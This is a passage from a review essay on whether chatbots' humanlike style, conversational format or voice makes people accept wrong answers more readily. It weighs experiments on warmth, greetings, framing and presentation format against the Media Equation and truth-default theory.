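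Whether people think they are talking to a human or an AI can still matter a great deal. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 people took part in online exchanges designed to build closeness quickly. The replies came from either people or an LLM, and the researchers varied whether participants thought a human or an AI had written them. In emotionally engaging exchanges, the LLM's replies created more closeness than the human ones, but only when participants thought a human had written them. At least for closeness, this counts against the claim that people respond socially to media regardless of what they know about them.

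People may also respond to a chatbot as a person and as a machine at the same time. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) conclude this from a meta-analysis of how customers respond to automated and human agents, and they describe automated agents as hybrids of the two. If so, users may not divide cleanly into those who treat a chatbot as a social partner and those who treat it as a tool. The same user might like a chatbot for its manners and believe it because they think computers are good with facts.

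### More humanlike chatbots compared with plainer ones

*A meta-analysis of the effect of chatbot anthropomorphism on the customer journey* (Yanxia, Shijia and Yuyang, 2024) pooled marketing studies on what happens when chatbots are made more humanlike, which comparisons between agents and humans do not show. Customers responded more positively to humanlike chatbots, but their negative attitudes were not reduced. The effect also depended on how the service turned out, which suggests that the benefit of a pleasant manner depends on whether the chatbot solves the problem. However, customer responses are a poor guide to belief, since someone can enjoy using a shop's chatbot and still doubt what it says about the refund policy.

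*Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of forty publications, looks at trust more directly. People who found a chatbot more humanlike also tended to trust it more, and the relationship was stronger in Eastern than in Western cultures. But these are correlations. Trusting a chatbot may lead people to see it as more humanlike, or a good chatbot may seem both more humanlike and more trustworthy. The null results of Schimmelpfennig and colleagues in Egypt, India and Japan do not contradict the correlation, since designers there may struggle to make a chatbot seem more human even if users who see it as more human trust it more.

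Experiments give better evidence of cause, and one has a recent near-replication. In *Menselijke chatbots*, Liebrecht and Van der Weegen (2019) had 125 people talk to customer service chatbots that did or did not use a "conversational human voice", the personal, informal style many companies now use with customers. They also varied brand familiarity. The near-replication, *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026), reports that the human style still increased social presence, and through it people's liking for the brand, but that the effects were generally smaller than in 2019. The style had no significant overall effect on how warm or competent people found the chatbot, and brand familiarity made no significant difference.

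The effects may be smaller because first reports of an effect often overestimate it. People may also have grown used to friendly chatbots, as Heyselaar would expect, or may now expect so much fluency from any chatbot that a few informal phrases add little. The human style made the chatbot feel more like a social partner without making it seem significantly more competent. Competence matters more when someone decides whether to believe an answer, so social cues do not necessarily lead people to accept errors.

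### Which predictions survive

The Media Equation predicts that people will respond socially to any chatbot, however plain, and that extra warmth may add little. This is still plausible, because chatbots are far more interactive than the computer tutor. But Heyselaar's result makes it hard to argue that a few words on a screen are always enough to prompt a social response. The small effects of a human style fit the prediction, but they would also fit if people respond only weakly to all chatbots.

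The prediction that has held up best is that knowing a chatbot is a machine does little to reduce trust. In the studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled, people relied on a partner about equally whether they thought it was an agent or a human. But they were less generous and less impressed when they thought it was an agent, so "whatever they know" is wrong as a general claim about social responses, though roughly right about average trust. These averages do not show whether people also rely equally on an agent and a human when both are wrong.

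The prediction that experience with computers does not stop people from treating them as social actors is now in serious doubt for politeness and unsettled for belief. The students in Heyselaar's study had grown up with computers, but the study did not compare people with more and less experience. Zhou and colleagues checked whether the gaps between agents and humans changed with the year of publication and found no reliable effect. But agents also became more capable over those years, and the novelty of each new kind may have offset people's growing familiarity with machines.

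The prediction with the least evidence is that a chatbot's apparent personal qualities change how much people believe it. Varying a chatbot's friendliness is a weak test, because people don't usually believe a stranger about visas just because the stranger is nice. Comparing a chatbot presented as a specialist with one presented as a generalist would be a better test. Heyselaar calls for direct replications of the other original experiments. For studying overtrust, replicating the ones on voices, personalities and praise would be more useful than testing politeness again.

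## Does a more humanlike style make people accept wrong answers?

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested this most directly in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave people the same right and wrong answers from a warm chatbot or a neutral one and counted how many of each people accepted.

### The same answers in two styles

The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with four options each. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 displayed its answer next to each question. Every participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones from the chatbot, and the researchers varied which ones were wrong. They chose questions that chatbots tend to get wrong because sources conflict or a detail is easy to miss. One question was which country has the most forest per person. French Guiana has more than any country, but it is a French territory, so the right answer at the time was Suriname.

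The researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral answers so that the content would be the same in both styles. Training a model to be warm instead could also have changed which answers it gave. The warm versions opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and closed with an offer to discuss the topic further. Both groups saw the answers in a chat window, so the experiment tests the effect of the chatbot's manner but not of the chat format.

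Participants could ask the chatbot follow-up questions, search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. They rated the warm chatbot's warmth at 5.7 out of 7 and the neutral one's at 4.8, so the experiment compared a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one.

The warm style roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer (an increase of 0.72 in log-odds, *p* = .030). For a typical participant, the probability of agreeing rose from about 35% with the neutral chatbot to 53% with the warm one (log-odds of −0.60 and 0.12).

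The effect is large, but the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 1.37, so the typical participant's probability of agreeing with the warm chatbot could be from 37% to 68%. The average difference across all participants was probably nearer 10 percentage points than 18, because some people agreed with the chatbot almost always and others almost never, and doubling their odds of agreeing hardly changes how often they agree.

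### Agreement with right answers

There is little sign that warmth raised agreement with wrong answers more than agreement with right ones, as it should have if it made people worse at spotting errors. The estimated effect for right answers was 0.66, within 0.06 of the effect for wrong answers, and each estimate has a standard error of more than 0.3. The *p*-value was just below the usual significance threshold of .05 for wrong answers and just above it for right ones (*p* = .057), but that does not show that the two effects differ.

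Warmth raised a typical participant's agreement with right answers from about 75% to 85%. Discernment fell from about 40 points to 32, mainly because agreement with right answers had less room to rise. The simplest reading is that warmth made people slightly more willing to agree with whatever the chatbot told them.

Even that conclusion is uncertain. Yazan and colleagues had predicted that warmth would increase agreement with the chatbot's answers in general, so the natural test uses all six questions together. The pooled estimate of 0.47 was not significant (*p* = .077). The researchers also tested wrong and right answers separately, and only the result for wrong answers was significant. Because it was one of three tests, its *p* = .030 is weaker evidence than it would be from a single planned test. However, all three estimates are in the same direction, which makes a modest general effect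 more likely than none.

The estimated effect of warmth may also be biased, because the researchers adjusted for factors they measured after participants had seen a warm or neutral answer. These were how much participants trusted chatbots, how confident they felt, how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot and how many web pages they opened. If warmth made people trust chatbots more, for example, adjusting for trust would hide part of warmth's effect. Simply comparing how often the two groups agreed would avoid this problem.

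### Why accuracy hardly changed

Participants agreed more often with the warm chatbot's wrong answers, but they did not get significantly fewer of those questions right (*p* = .347). A typical participant's estimated accuracy on them was about 15% with the neutral chatbot and 12% with the warm one. Agreeing more often did not have to lower accuracy much, because each question had four options and only about a quarter of the people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer chose the right one. Across all six questions, accuracy was slightly higher with the warm chatbot, though this difference could easily be chance.

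The extra agreement can still do harm. In a quiz, doubting a wrong answer helps only if the person then picks the right one. But a traveller who doubts a chatbot's visa advice doesn't have to guess the right rule, because the doubt may be enough to make them check the embassy's website. If warmth removes that doubt, it could do more harm to the traveller than it did in the experiment.

Participants could agree with the chatbot's wrong answer without believing the chatbot, because the researchers had deliberately used the most common misleading answer from search results. For a question about plant biodiversity in South America, the chatbot answered Venezuela. The right answer was Colombia, but a Wikipedia page also ranked Venezuela higher, so a participant who looked it up could have found the same mistake there.

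Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Checking depended mostly on the person, with 82 participants opening ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Many people dropped out when they learned they would have to install the browser extension, so those who stayed may not have been typical users.

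Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth has its effect later, when someone has seen conflicting sources and has to choose between them, and that a friendly tone then makes people favour the chatbot without noticing. When the researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to trust an answer, only seven mentioned warmth, four of them as a negative. This is consistent with the Media Equation, in which people don't realise that they are responding socially, but also with warmth having no effect at all. And if warmth raises agreement with right and wrong answers equally, agreement with the wrong ones needs no special explanation.

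Some people say they would knowingly put up with errors from a humanlike chatbot. In a survey of 173 people, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025), in *Personality over Precision*, asked whether respondents would prefer ChatGPT to Google because it is humanlike, "despite incorrect or misleading information". On a five-point scale of agreement, daily users of both services averaged 3.5, and people who used only Google daily averaged 2.7. But daily users of both also averaged 3.5 when the reason given was that ChatGPT is easier to use, so humanlikeness appealed to them no more than ease of use did.

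### A game of trust

The strongest evidence against an effect of humanlike design comes from a trust game run by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues. Their 2,400 participants talked with chatbots that varied in how humanlike they were, then played the game. Each player started with 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot decided how many to return. A player who sent 50 points, for example, gave the chatbot 150. If it returned 75, the player finished with 125, and if it returned nothing, with 50.

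The amounts players sent to the most and least humanlike versions differed by 0.002 standard deviations, and with about 600 people per version, the researchers could rule out a difference as large as 0.2. This is good evidence that the humanlike design had little or no effect on how people played the game.

The game is much weaker evidence about whether players would believe a wrong answer. Players had to guess whether the chatbot would share, and the researchers had told them that its goal was to maximise its own points. In a game with a single round, a chatbot with that goal should return nothing, however friendly it was beforehand. A player might expect it to return nothing and still believe what it says about visas. The small talk before the game also included no important claim for players to accept or reject.

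The researchers also asked more directly about credibility, including whether people trusted the chatbot's information to be correct. The humanlike design did not significantly increase self-reported trust either. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that, in everyday conversations, humanlike design did not produce the overtrust that critics expect. But they did not record whether the chatbot's statements were true, so they could not tell overtrust from deserved trust.

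The overall averages may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, people who used a more humanlike chatbot reported more trust in it, were keener to use it again and saw it more as a friend. In Japan, the version with a human name, emoji and an informal tone, but without the warmer manner, reduced all three. The researchers suggest that Japanese users may be more familiar with humanlike machines and quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic.

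These results are exploratory. The groups within each country were small, and the researchers compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries. That makes 108 comparisons, about five of which would look significant by chance even if the design had no effect. The researchers wrote down their plan in advance but, because of an upload error, did not formally register it. The contrast between Brazil and Japan justifies larger experiments there, but not yet different chatbot designs for the two countries.

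The experiment may also have varied cues that users don't care about much. When the researchers asked an earlier group of 1,100 people what made a chatbot seem human or not, about 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% mentioned how well the chatbot understood their perspective, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth. Even the plainest version in the later experiment could hold a fluent conversation, so it already had the quality people mentioned most.

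### Warmth and competence

Kadambi and colleagues varied competence as well as warmth, and competence mattered far more for trust. In this part of their experiment, 58 people chatted with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 instructed to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of each trait. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale. The same change in warmth raised it by 0.6 points, almost all of it between minimal and medium. An unfriendly chatbot may therefore lose some trust, but making a friendly one friendlier seems to add little.

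Participants noticed the changes in warmth and competence about equally, so the comparison between them is fair in that respect. Ratings of warmth rose by 2.8 points and ratings of competence by 3.0.

Humanlikeness, by contrast, depended on warmth, which raised it by 1.3 points, and on the topic. In the same part of the experiment, people found the chatbot more humanlike when discussing relationships or a healthy lifestyle than when discussing biology or history (4.1 against 3.3), but they did not trust it significantly more. If seeming human were the main source of trust, warmth and topic should have affected trust much more than they did.

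Warmth might still affect belief by making a chatbot seem more competent. Participants in the study by Kadambi's team rated the warmest version 0.4 points more competent than the coldest, but Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no such effect in their larger experiment. The results may differ because Kadambi's team included a chatbot with minimal warmth, while the plainest version in the larger experiment was merely factual and neutral.

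Participants put less trust in a chatbot that was instructed to be incompetent. Such a chatbot presumably deserves less trust, so the effect of competence is not necessarily overtrust. The researchers did not test the worrying case, which is whether people could tell when a chatbot that seemed competent was wrong.

They also collected only ratings, which can differ from what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants judged LLM advisers to be more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones. Yet their decisions about how to donate money did not differ according to whether they had taken advice from an LLM, a human or nobody.

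### Greetings and the word "I"

In *Rel-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) separated a chatbot's manner from its answers by hiding the answers. Fifty people played a trivia game in which they saw a question and only the beginning of an AI agent's reply, such as "I believe it's...". They could rely on the hidden answer, which gained them points if it was right and lost them points if it was wrong, or say they would look it up later, which scored nothing. Everyone played with two agents, one that began half of its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" and one that used no greetings.

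On average, the greetings raised ratings of warmth by 33%, competence by 8% and humanlikeness by 5%, but they raised reliance by only 1.7%. Even this small effect does not seem to have required humanlikeness. An offer to assist made the agent seem 8% less humanlike, perhaps because it sounded like a call centre, but still raised reliance by 1.7%.

The researchers put more weight on the finding that people who thought the greetings made the agent more competent also relied on it more. Reliance differed by 30% between those whose impressions of its competence had changed most and least. Perceived competence predicted reliance better than perceived warmth or humanlikeness did. But players gave these ratings after the game, and some may have rated the agent as competent because they had relied on it many times. The average effect of adding greetings is better evidence of whether they increase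 reliance, and that effect was small.

In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o used first-person pronouns so much more often than other signs of personhood that the researchers had to plot them separately. Removing "I" might therefore seem an easy way to make a chatbot less humanlike and its errors less convincing.

The Media Equation gives little reason to expect that removing "I" from a chatbot's answers would make people rely on them less, since people in the original politeness experiment responded socially to a computer that never called itself "I". In some cases, removing the word could make people rely on a chatbot more. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues cite an experiment on medical questions by Kim and colleagues (2024), in which people relied less on answers that expressed doubt in the first person than on answers that expressed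 it impersonally. "I'm not sure" may be a more effective warning than "it is unclear", perhaps because people are used to hearing it from someone who doesn't know the answer.

If so, a social response to the chatbot helped people be cautious. A designer who removed every "I" would weaken these warnings, along with any undeserved credibility the word gives to confident answers. But Kim's result concerns only expressions of doubt, so it does not show whether people are more likely to believe a confident wrong answer with "I" or without it.

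### What people hear about chatbots

People also form impressions of chatbots from advertisements, news stories and company websites, which often describe them in human terms. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, asked people to choose between descriptions of AI products with and without humanlike wording. When the humanlike wording presented the product as thinking or knowing, people chose that description as the one they would personally trust 56.5% of the time. Wording that gave the product agency, or described it with biological metaphors, had no significant effect. The 56.5% result is only slightly above an even split, and the wording may have increased trust by suggesting that the product was capable.

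In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way LLMs are presented affects how much people rely on them. Participants watched either no video or a video of about five minutes that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions. In the first experiment, with 470 people, those who watched the companion video found LLMs more humanlike and were more likely to credit them with abilities such as having intentions, but they did not trust LLMs more. Their trust in what LLMs produce averaged 4.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.8 for those who watched the tool video.

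In the second experiment, 604 people answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictitious LLM called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half, including both right and wrong ones, contradicted themselves. One answer included the claims that people can scuba dive at a sunken city and that diving in the area is completely banned.

The companion video again led people to attribute more mental abilities to LLMs, but it did not significantly change how often they agreed with Theta. Agreement was between 74% and 77% in all four groups. This counts against a simple version of the argument that people accept a chatbot's answers because they think it has a mind. A video is a weaker influence than months of conversation, though. The experiment also does not test a humanlike style, because all the groups read the same answers.

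The machine video did make people more careful about Theta's self-contradictory answers. Those who had watched it accepted 57% of these answers, compared with 62% across all groups, and accepted consistent answers about as often as everyone else. Thinking of an LLM as a machine may encourage people to read its answers more critically.

Careful reading catches contradictions but not wrong answers that make sense. The questions were hard, and participants agreed with 80% of Theta's wrong answers and 71% of its right ones. That difference was not statistically reliable, but participants clearly could not tell Theta's wrong answers from its right ones, whichever video they had seen. Chen and colleagues suggest that some people already held mistaken beliefs that matched the wrong answers.

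### Friendly directions

A friendly manner may also make people more likely to follow good advice. Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Style*, asked people to find an embassy on a city map with directions from a chatbot called NAVI. It gave everyone the same correct route, but was friendly and encouraging with 155 people and brief and direct with 157. In the friendly group, 76% found the embassy, compared with 62% in the direct group. The friendly group was also more satisfied with the conversation, although they did not find it significantly more natural and humanlike.

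We would expect this if warmth makes people more willing to accept any answer, since accepting more answers helps when they are all correct. That explanation would also fit the similar effects that Yazan and colleagues estimated for right and wrong answers. But the friendly version of NAVI also repeated instructions when people seemed confused and sometimes mentioned nearby landmarks, so people may have done better because it explained the route better.

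A third group, who followed written instructions without a chatbot, did best. Among those who used NAVI, frequent chatbot users were more satisfied with the conversation but less likely to find the embassy. This is only a correlation, but it is another case in which greater satisfaction with a chatbot did not accompany better results.

To test whether friendliness also makes people accept wrong directions, the researchers could have NAVI give some participants a wrong route that conflicts with the map. If friendliness only makes directions easier to follow, people using the friendly version should notice the conflict as often as people using the other version. More of them should end up at the wrong building if it makes them more credulous.

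In the experiments in the table, only Yazan's and Chen's teams counted how often people accepted wrong answers, and only Yazan's team also varied the chatbot's style.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yazan and colleagues | Warm or neutral style | Agreement with right and wrong answers | More agreement with wrong answers; similar but non-significant estimate for right ones |
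| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Humanlike design and manner | Points sent in a trust game | No difference |
| Kadambi and colleagues | Warmth and competence | Trust ratings | Large effect of competence, small effect of warmth |
| Zhou, Hwang and colleagues | Greetings | Reliance on hidden answers | Increase of 1.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Video about machines, tools or companions | Agreement with right and wrong answers | No overall difference; machine video reduced agreement with self-contradictory answers |
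| Derner and colleagues | Friendly or direct style | Success in following a correct route | 76% with the friendly style, 62% with the direct one |

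## Does presenting an answer as a conversation make it more credible?

Most experiments on warm or friendly wording compare one chatbot with another, so they cannot show whether the conversational format itself makes people more likely to believe an answer. To test this, researchers have to show the same words to some people as a conversation and to others as an ordinary page.

### Why a reply might invite belief

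Paul Grice, whose rules of conversation Reeves and Nass discussed, thought that people in a conversation usually try to cooperate. One of his rules is "Try to make your contribution one that is true", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* quotes it. Course notes from the University of Washington list two more specific rules under it: do not say what you believe to be false, and do not say anything for which you lack adequate evidence. A chatbot that makes up a visa requirement breaks the second, whether or not it has beliefs.

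Listeners also use the maxims to work out what a speaker has left unsaid. In one of Grice's examples, a driver mentions being low on petrol and someone replies that there is a station around the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the station were closed, so the driver assumes it is open. The influencer Mery Caldass may have made a similar inference when ChatGPT told her, correctly, that she didn't need a visa for Puerto Rico. A cooperative human adviser who gave that answer would be implying that she needed no other travel authorisation either.

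Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, argues that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers doubt. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine (2021) proposes that without a trigger, people often don't consider that they might be deceived. For example, psychologists sometimes have an assistant pose as another participant, and the real participants almost never suspect it. People are also poor at spotting lies even when they are looking for them. According to Levine's *When to believe lies*, they classify 54% of statements correctly on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and they still believe more often than they doubt.

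This truth-default theory could explain why people would believe whatever they treat as a person, which the Media Equation does not. But Levine describes the default as applying "when we communicate with other people", so extending it to chatbots assumes that the Media Equation is right. The theory is also about lies, and *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* points out that a false statement is a lie only if the speaker means to deceive. A traveller may be sure that ChatGPT has no motive to lie about visas and still doubt that it knows the rules.

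The default may also apply outside conversation. Levine drew partly on the psychologist Dan Gilbert, who argued that people accept a statement in the act of understanding it and can reject it only afterwards, with effort. If Gilbert is right, people at first believe an encyclopedia as readily as a chatbot, and conversation matters only if it makes later doubt less likely. It might do so by hiding things that would normally prompt doubt. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that in a chat the same assistant may make a claim, name the authority for it and describe the evidence, which makes it harder to tell a source from a summary of it.

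If conversation suppresses doubt, a simple model suggests that it would mainly increase acceptance of false answers. Suppose readers examine an answer closely with probability *c* and otherwise accept it. When they examine it, they reject a false answer with probability *d* and mistakenly reject a true one with probability *e*. They therefore accept a share 1 − *cd* of false answers and 1 − *ce* of true ones, and their discernment, the difference between these shares, is *c*(*d* − *e*). If *d* is 60%, *e* is 10%, and conversation lowers *c* from 80% to 50%, acceptance of false answers rises from 52% to 70%, but acceptance of true ones rises only from 92% to 95%, so discernment falls from 40 to 25 percentage points.

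Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, describe a rival explanation for people's tendency to believe, in which people who lack good cues make an educated guess based on the fact that most communication is honest. On this view, people should believe a chatbot less if they think chatbots are often wrong, however conversational it is.

### The same text as a page, a chat or a voice

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments on the effect of format, with 1,222 people in Britain. Participants received short answers to general questions, such as how many people died when the Titanic sank. One group read the answers on a static page that looked like Wikipedia, another watched a video of a chatbot typing them out, and a third heard them from a voice assistant.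 The information was identical in all three formats.

Half the answers each participant received were accurate, and the other half contained two to four errors. A careful reader could catch some of these errors without knowing the subject, such as the advice to make loud noises when meeting a wolf so as not to be noticed. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was.

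In both experiments, people found the information more credible from the voice assistant than from the encyclopedia page, and they were worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones. The results for the text chatbot were less consistent.

| Difference in discernment | Experiment 1 (556 people) | Experiment 2 (666 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Voice and page | Lower with voice (*p* < .001) | Lower with voice (*p* = .008) |
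| Typing chatbot and page | Not significant (*p* = .212) | Lower with chatbot (*p* = .029) |
| Voice and typing chatbot | Lower with voice (*p* = .02) | Not significant (*p* = .665) |

The evidence that a typed conversation reduces discernment therefore rests mainly on the second experiment. Anderl and colleagues had predicted that result after exploring the data from the first, which strengthens the evidence. But they dropped two of the six topics, so the second experiment did not exactly repeat the first. The chatbot's text also appeared gradually in a video, while people with the static page could read at their own pace, which may have made errors easier to catch.

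Brand names do not seem to have mattered. In the second experiment, half the participants saw or heard versions without the names Wikipedia, ChatGPT or Alexa, and the pattern was the same.

When Anderl and colleagues asked about trust in general, participants rated online encyclopedias as more trustworthy than chatbots or voice assistants, the reverse of how they rated the actual answers. The educated-guess explanation does not easily explain this, since people who base their guesses on a source's reliability should have believed the encyclopedia more. The result fits better with the Media Equation, in which people's general opinions about machines have little effect on how they respond to a particular one.

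Participants only watched or listened to someone else's exchange. Anderl and colleagues expect a stronger effect in a real conversation, where people should have a greater sense of dealing with someone. That is plausible, but people who choose their own questions may also know more about the subject, care more about the answer and ask the chatbot to explain a contradiction. They can also look things up. Because the researchers excluded the 94 participants who had looked things up, the results describe people who relied on their own judgement.

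### What a voice adds

Listeners can't easily go back over an answer, and this alone could explain why people missed more errors in the voice assistant's answers. To separate this practical effect from a social effect of voice, a study would need to also show the text on the screen.

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) tested whether a voice makes a chatbot's answers more credible. In the study, 2,165 people in the United States asked a simulated chatbot twenty preset questions about health, careers, medications, travel and cooking. Everyone could read the answers in a chat window, and half also heard a computer-generated voice speak them. The people who heard the voice found the system more humanlike and rated its answers as more accurate. Being unable to reread the answers can't explain this difference, because both groups had the text.

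However, the voice did not make people rate the system as more trustworthy overall, or make them less likely to say they would check the answers elsewhere. The experiment also did not compare right answers with wrong ones. It shows that a voice can raise credibility, but the evidence that a voice makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones comes from experiments in which listeners had no text to reread.

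### An article, a chatbot and a forum

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, added a conversational format written by people, the forum thread. They showed 405 people in Poland four health claims as screenshots of an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum thread. The two true claims were that warm foot baths can help reduce a fever and that vitamin C does not prevent infections. One false claim promoted drinking or otherwise using one's own urine as a treatment, and the other was that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. Participants rated each text's credibility from 1 to 5.

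| Format | True claims | False claims | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.0 |
| Chatbot conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.5 |
| Forum thread | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.4 |

The format made no significant difference to the credibility of the true claims, but the false ones were more credible in both conversational formats. The true claims had room to rise, since they averaged only about 3.2 out of 5. Discernment was about half as large with the chatbot as with the article. The simple model predicts this pattern if conversation suppresses doubt. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, by contrast, a warm style had similar estimated effects on agreement with right and wrong answers.

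The average rating for false claims stayed below the midpoint of 3 in every format, so participants on average doubted them less but did not come to believe them. The researchers had asked participants to judge credibility, which may have made them more sceptical than someone who asks a chatbot about blood pressure at home without that prompt. Levine counts a request to rate honesty as a trigger for doubt, and a question about credibility probably has a similar effect.

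People who used chatbots more often did not find the chatbot's claims any more or less credible (*r* = .01). This supports the prediction that experience offers little protection, though it is only a correlation among 146 people.

The extra credibility does not seem to depend on the answer coming from a machine, because participants found false claims more credible from forum users than from ChatGPT. Conversation may matter in itself, or people may believe a chatbot partly because it resembles a person. But the forum thread had a username that suggested expertise in health, so readers may have believed the post because they took the writer for a doctor. The thread also had voting controls, while the article had a photograph and sharing buttons, and these differences could have affected credibility too.

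Because there were only two false claims, the result may also depend on the particular texts. An article that recommends urine therapy may look like it comes from a disreputable website, whereas the same advice is less surprising on a forum. If so, the article format made these claims seem less credible than it usually would, and the difference might not appear with a more ordinary false claim.

In an earlier experiment, *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), Huschens, Briesch and colleagues found no effect of format. They showed 606 people the same encyclopedia-style texts as images of ChatGPT, Wikipedia or plain text, and ratings of competence and trustworthiness were almost identical. Anderl and colleagues suggest that the images made ChatGPT's conversational nature less noticeable, but Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero also used still images and found an effect. A better explanation may be that all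 the texts in the earlier experiment were accurate. Format made no difference to true claims in the Polish experiment either, so an experiment without errors could easily miss the effect.

### When conversation makes people more suspicious

If people apply Grice's maxims to machines, they should also notice when a machine is uncooperative. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* (Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater, 2024) reports evidence of this from three experiments. In the first, people considered a restaurant whose hygiene grade was missing. Some saw a Yelp listing that marked the grade as "Not Reported by Owner". Others heard a phone call in which the restaurant's host said "I'm not prepared to share that information". Those who heard the call were much less willing to eat there, and a pause before the refusal made them even less willing.

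The host's reply was also blunter than the listing, which could explain the difference. The second experiment used Google Assistant, which said that the owner had decided not to report the grade. The exchange again put people off more than the listing did, whether they heard it or read it as a chat, though hearing it had the larger effect. The third experiment used the same wording in both formats. People learned from either a screenshot or a spoken exchange with the assistant that a dog walker "has not enabled the customer references feature". Those who heard it were less likely to say they would hire him and more likely to remember that the references were missing.

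These results seem to contradict the finding that conversation makes people less critical. The difference may be that someone in Gurney and colleagues' conversations said openly that information was missing. An open refusal gives people a clear reason to doubt, and they seem to give it more weight in a conversation than on a page. The false health claims gave no such reason, and neither did ChatGPT's answer to Caldass, which didn't mention that there were other entry rules to check. If it had said that it only considered visas, she might have taken the warning more seriously than a similar note on a website.

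Researchers could test this explanation by leaving the hygiene grade out of both the listing and the conversation without saying so. If people notice only announced omissions, the conversation should make them no more suspicious than the listing does, and perhaps less.

### Is social presence the cause?

The Media Equation implies that conversation increases credibility because it makes people feel they are dealing with someone. Anderl and colleagues measured this feeling, called social presence, after participants had rated all the answers. In both experiments, it averaged higher for the typing chatbot (3.7 and 3.5 on a seven-point scale) and the voice (3.4 and 3.3) than for the page (2.5 and 2.6). People who reported more social presence also tended to find the information more credible.

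The researchers combined these results in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They multiplied the effect of format on social presence (*a*) by the change in credibility associated with each extra point of social presence among people who saw the same format (*b*). If a chatbot raises social presence by one point, and each extra point is associated with a 0.1-point increase in credibility, the estimated effect on credibility through social presence is 0.1 points.

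Random assignment to a format makes *a* a sound estimate of cause and effect, but nobody assigned people to feel more or less social presence, so *b* is only a correlation. People who give generous ratings will tend to rate both social presence and credibility highly. Others may believe the answers first and then infer that something intelligent wrote them. In either case, *b* would be positive even if increasing social presence had no effect on credibility. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* similarly notes that when people rate a source and its message at the same time, the ratings do not show which judgement came first. Anderl and colleagues warn against reading their analysis as proof of cause.

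Other results also suggest that social presence is an incomplete explanation. In the first experiment, people found the voice more credible than the typing chatbot, although it did not produce more social presence. The direct effect of conversation was also about as large after accounting for social presence, enjoyment and processing fluency as it was before. The researchers suggest that these factors cancelled out, because the conversational formats felt more social but were harder to take in. The analysis also predicted how credible people found the information overall, not how well they told accurate answers from inaccurate ones, so even if social presence did raise credibility, that would not explain why people missed errors.

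### Separating turn-taking, voice and apparent personhood

A better test would independently vary turn-taking, voice and the stated source of the answers. Half the participants would ask a chatbot questions and get the answers one at a time, while the others would read the same questions and answers on a page. Everyone would see the text on screen, and half of each group would also hear the answers spoken. The researchers would tell half the participants in each of these four groups that a person had written the answers, and the rest that a computer had generated them.

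Saying whether a person or a computer wrote an answer can also change how expert readers think the writer is, which was a problem with the forum thread. The researchers could first test descriptions of the human writer and the computer on other people, and use a pair that leads them to expect equally accurate answers. They would also need dozens of topics, each with a true and a false answer. Participants could make decisions that depend on the answers, with the option of checking them at a small cost, instead of rating credibility, which may trigger doubt.

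This gives eight groups, but every participant contributes to all three comparisons. With 1,600 participants, each comparison would be between two halves of 800. That would be enough to detect a difference in discernment of about 0.14 standard deviations 80% of the time.

Weak evidence suggests that seeming to be a person makes little difference to how persuasive an adviser is. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants discussed questions with either an LLM or a human adviser, and 94% of those with the LLM recognised it as an AI. Those with a human adviser were about evenly split on whether they were talking to a person. The human adviser persuaded about half of them whichever they believed (51% and 47%). But participants formed these beliefs themselves, so something in the conversation may have affected both their belief about the adviser and whether they were persuaded.

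If Reeves and Nass are right, turn-taking and voice should reduce discernment even among people who know that a computer generated the answers. If Levine's default applies only to what other people say, discernment should fall mainly among those who think a person wrote the answers. If only the voice matters, the Media Equation would apply more to spoken assistants than to the typed answers that misled Caldass and Pollard.

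## Are chatbots believed because they seem human or because they are machines?

People might believe a chatbot because it is a machine, even if it sounds human. S. Shyam Sundar, who had worked with Nass on whether people respond to a computer or to its programmer, set out the basis for this idea in 2008. In Sundar's MAIN model (modality, agency, interactivity and navigability), interface features trigger rules of thumb that people use to judge credibility. One of these rules is the machine heuristic. For example, someone who learns that a computer chose the day's top news stories may assume that the choice was free of human bias.

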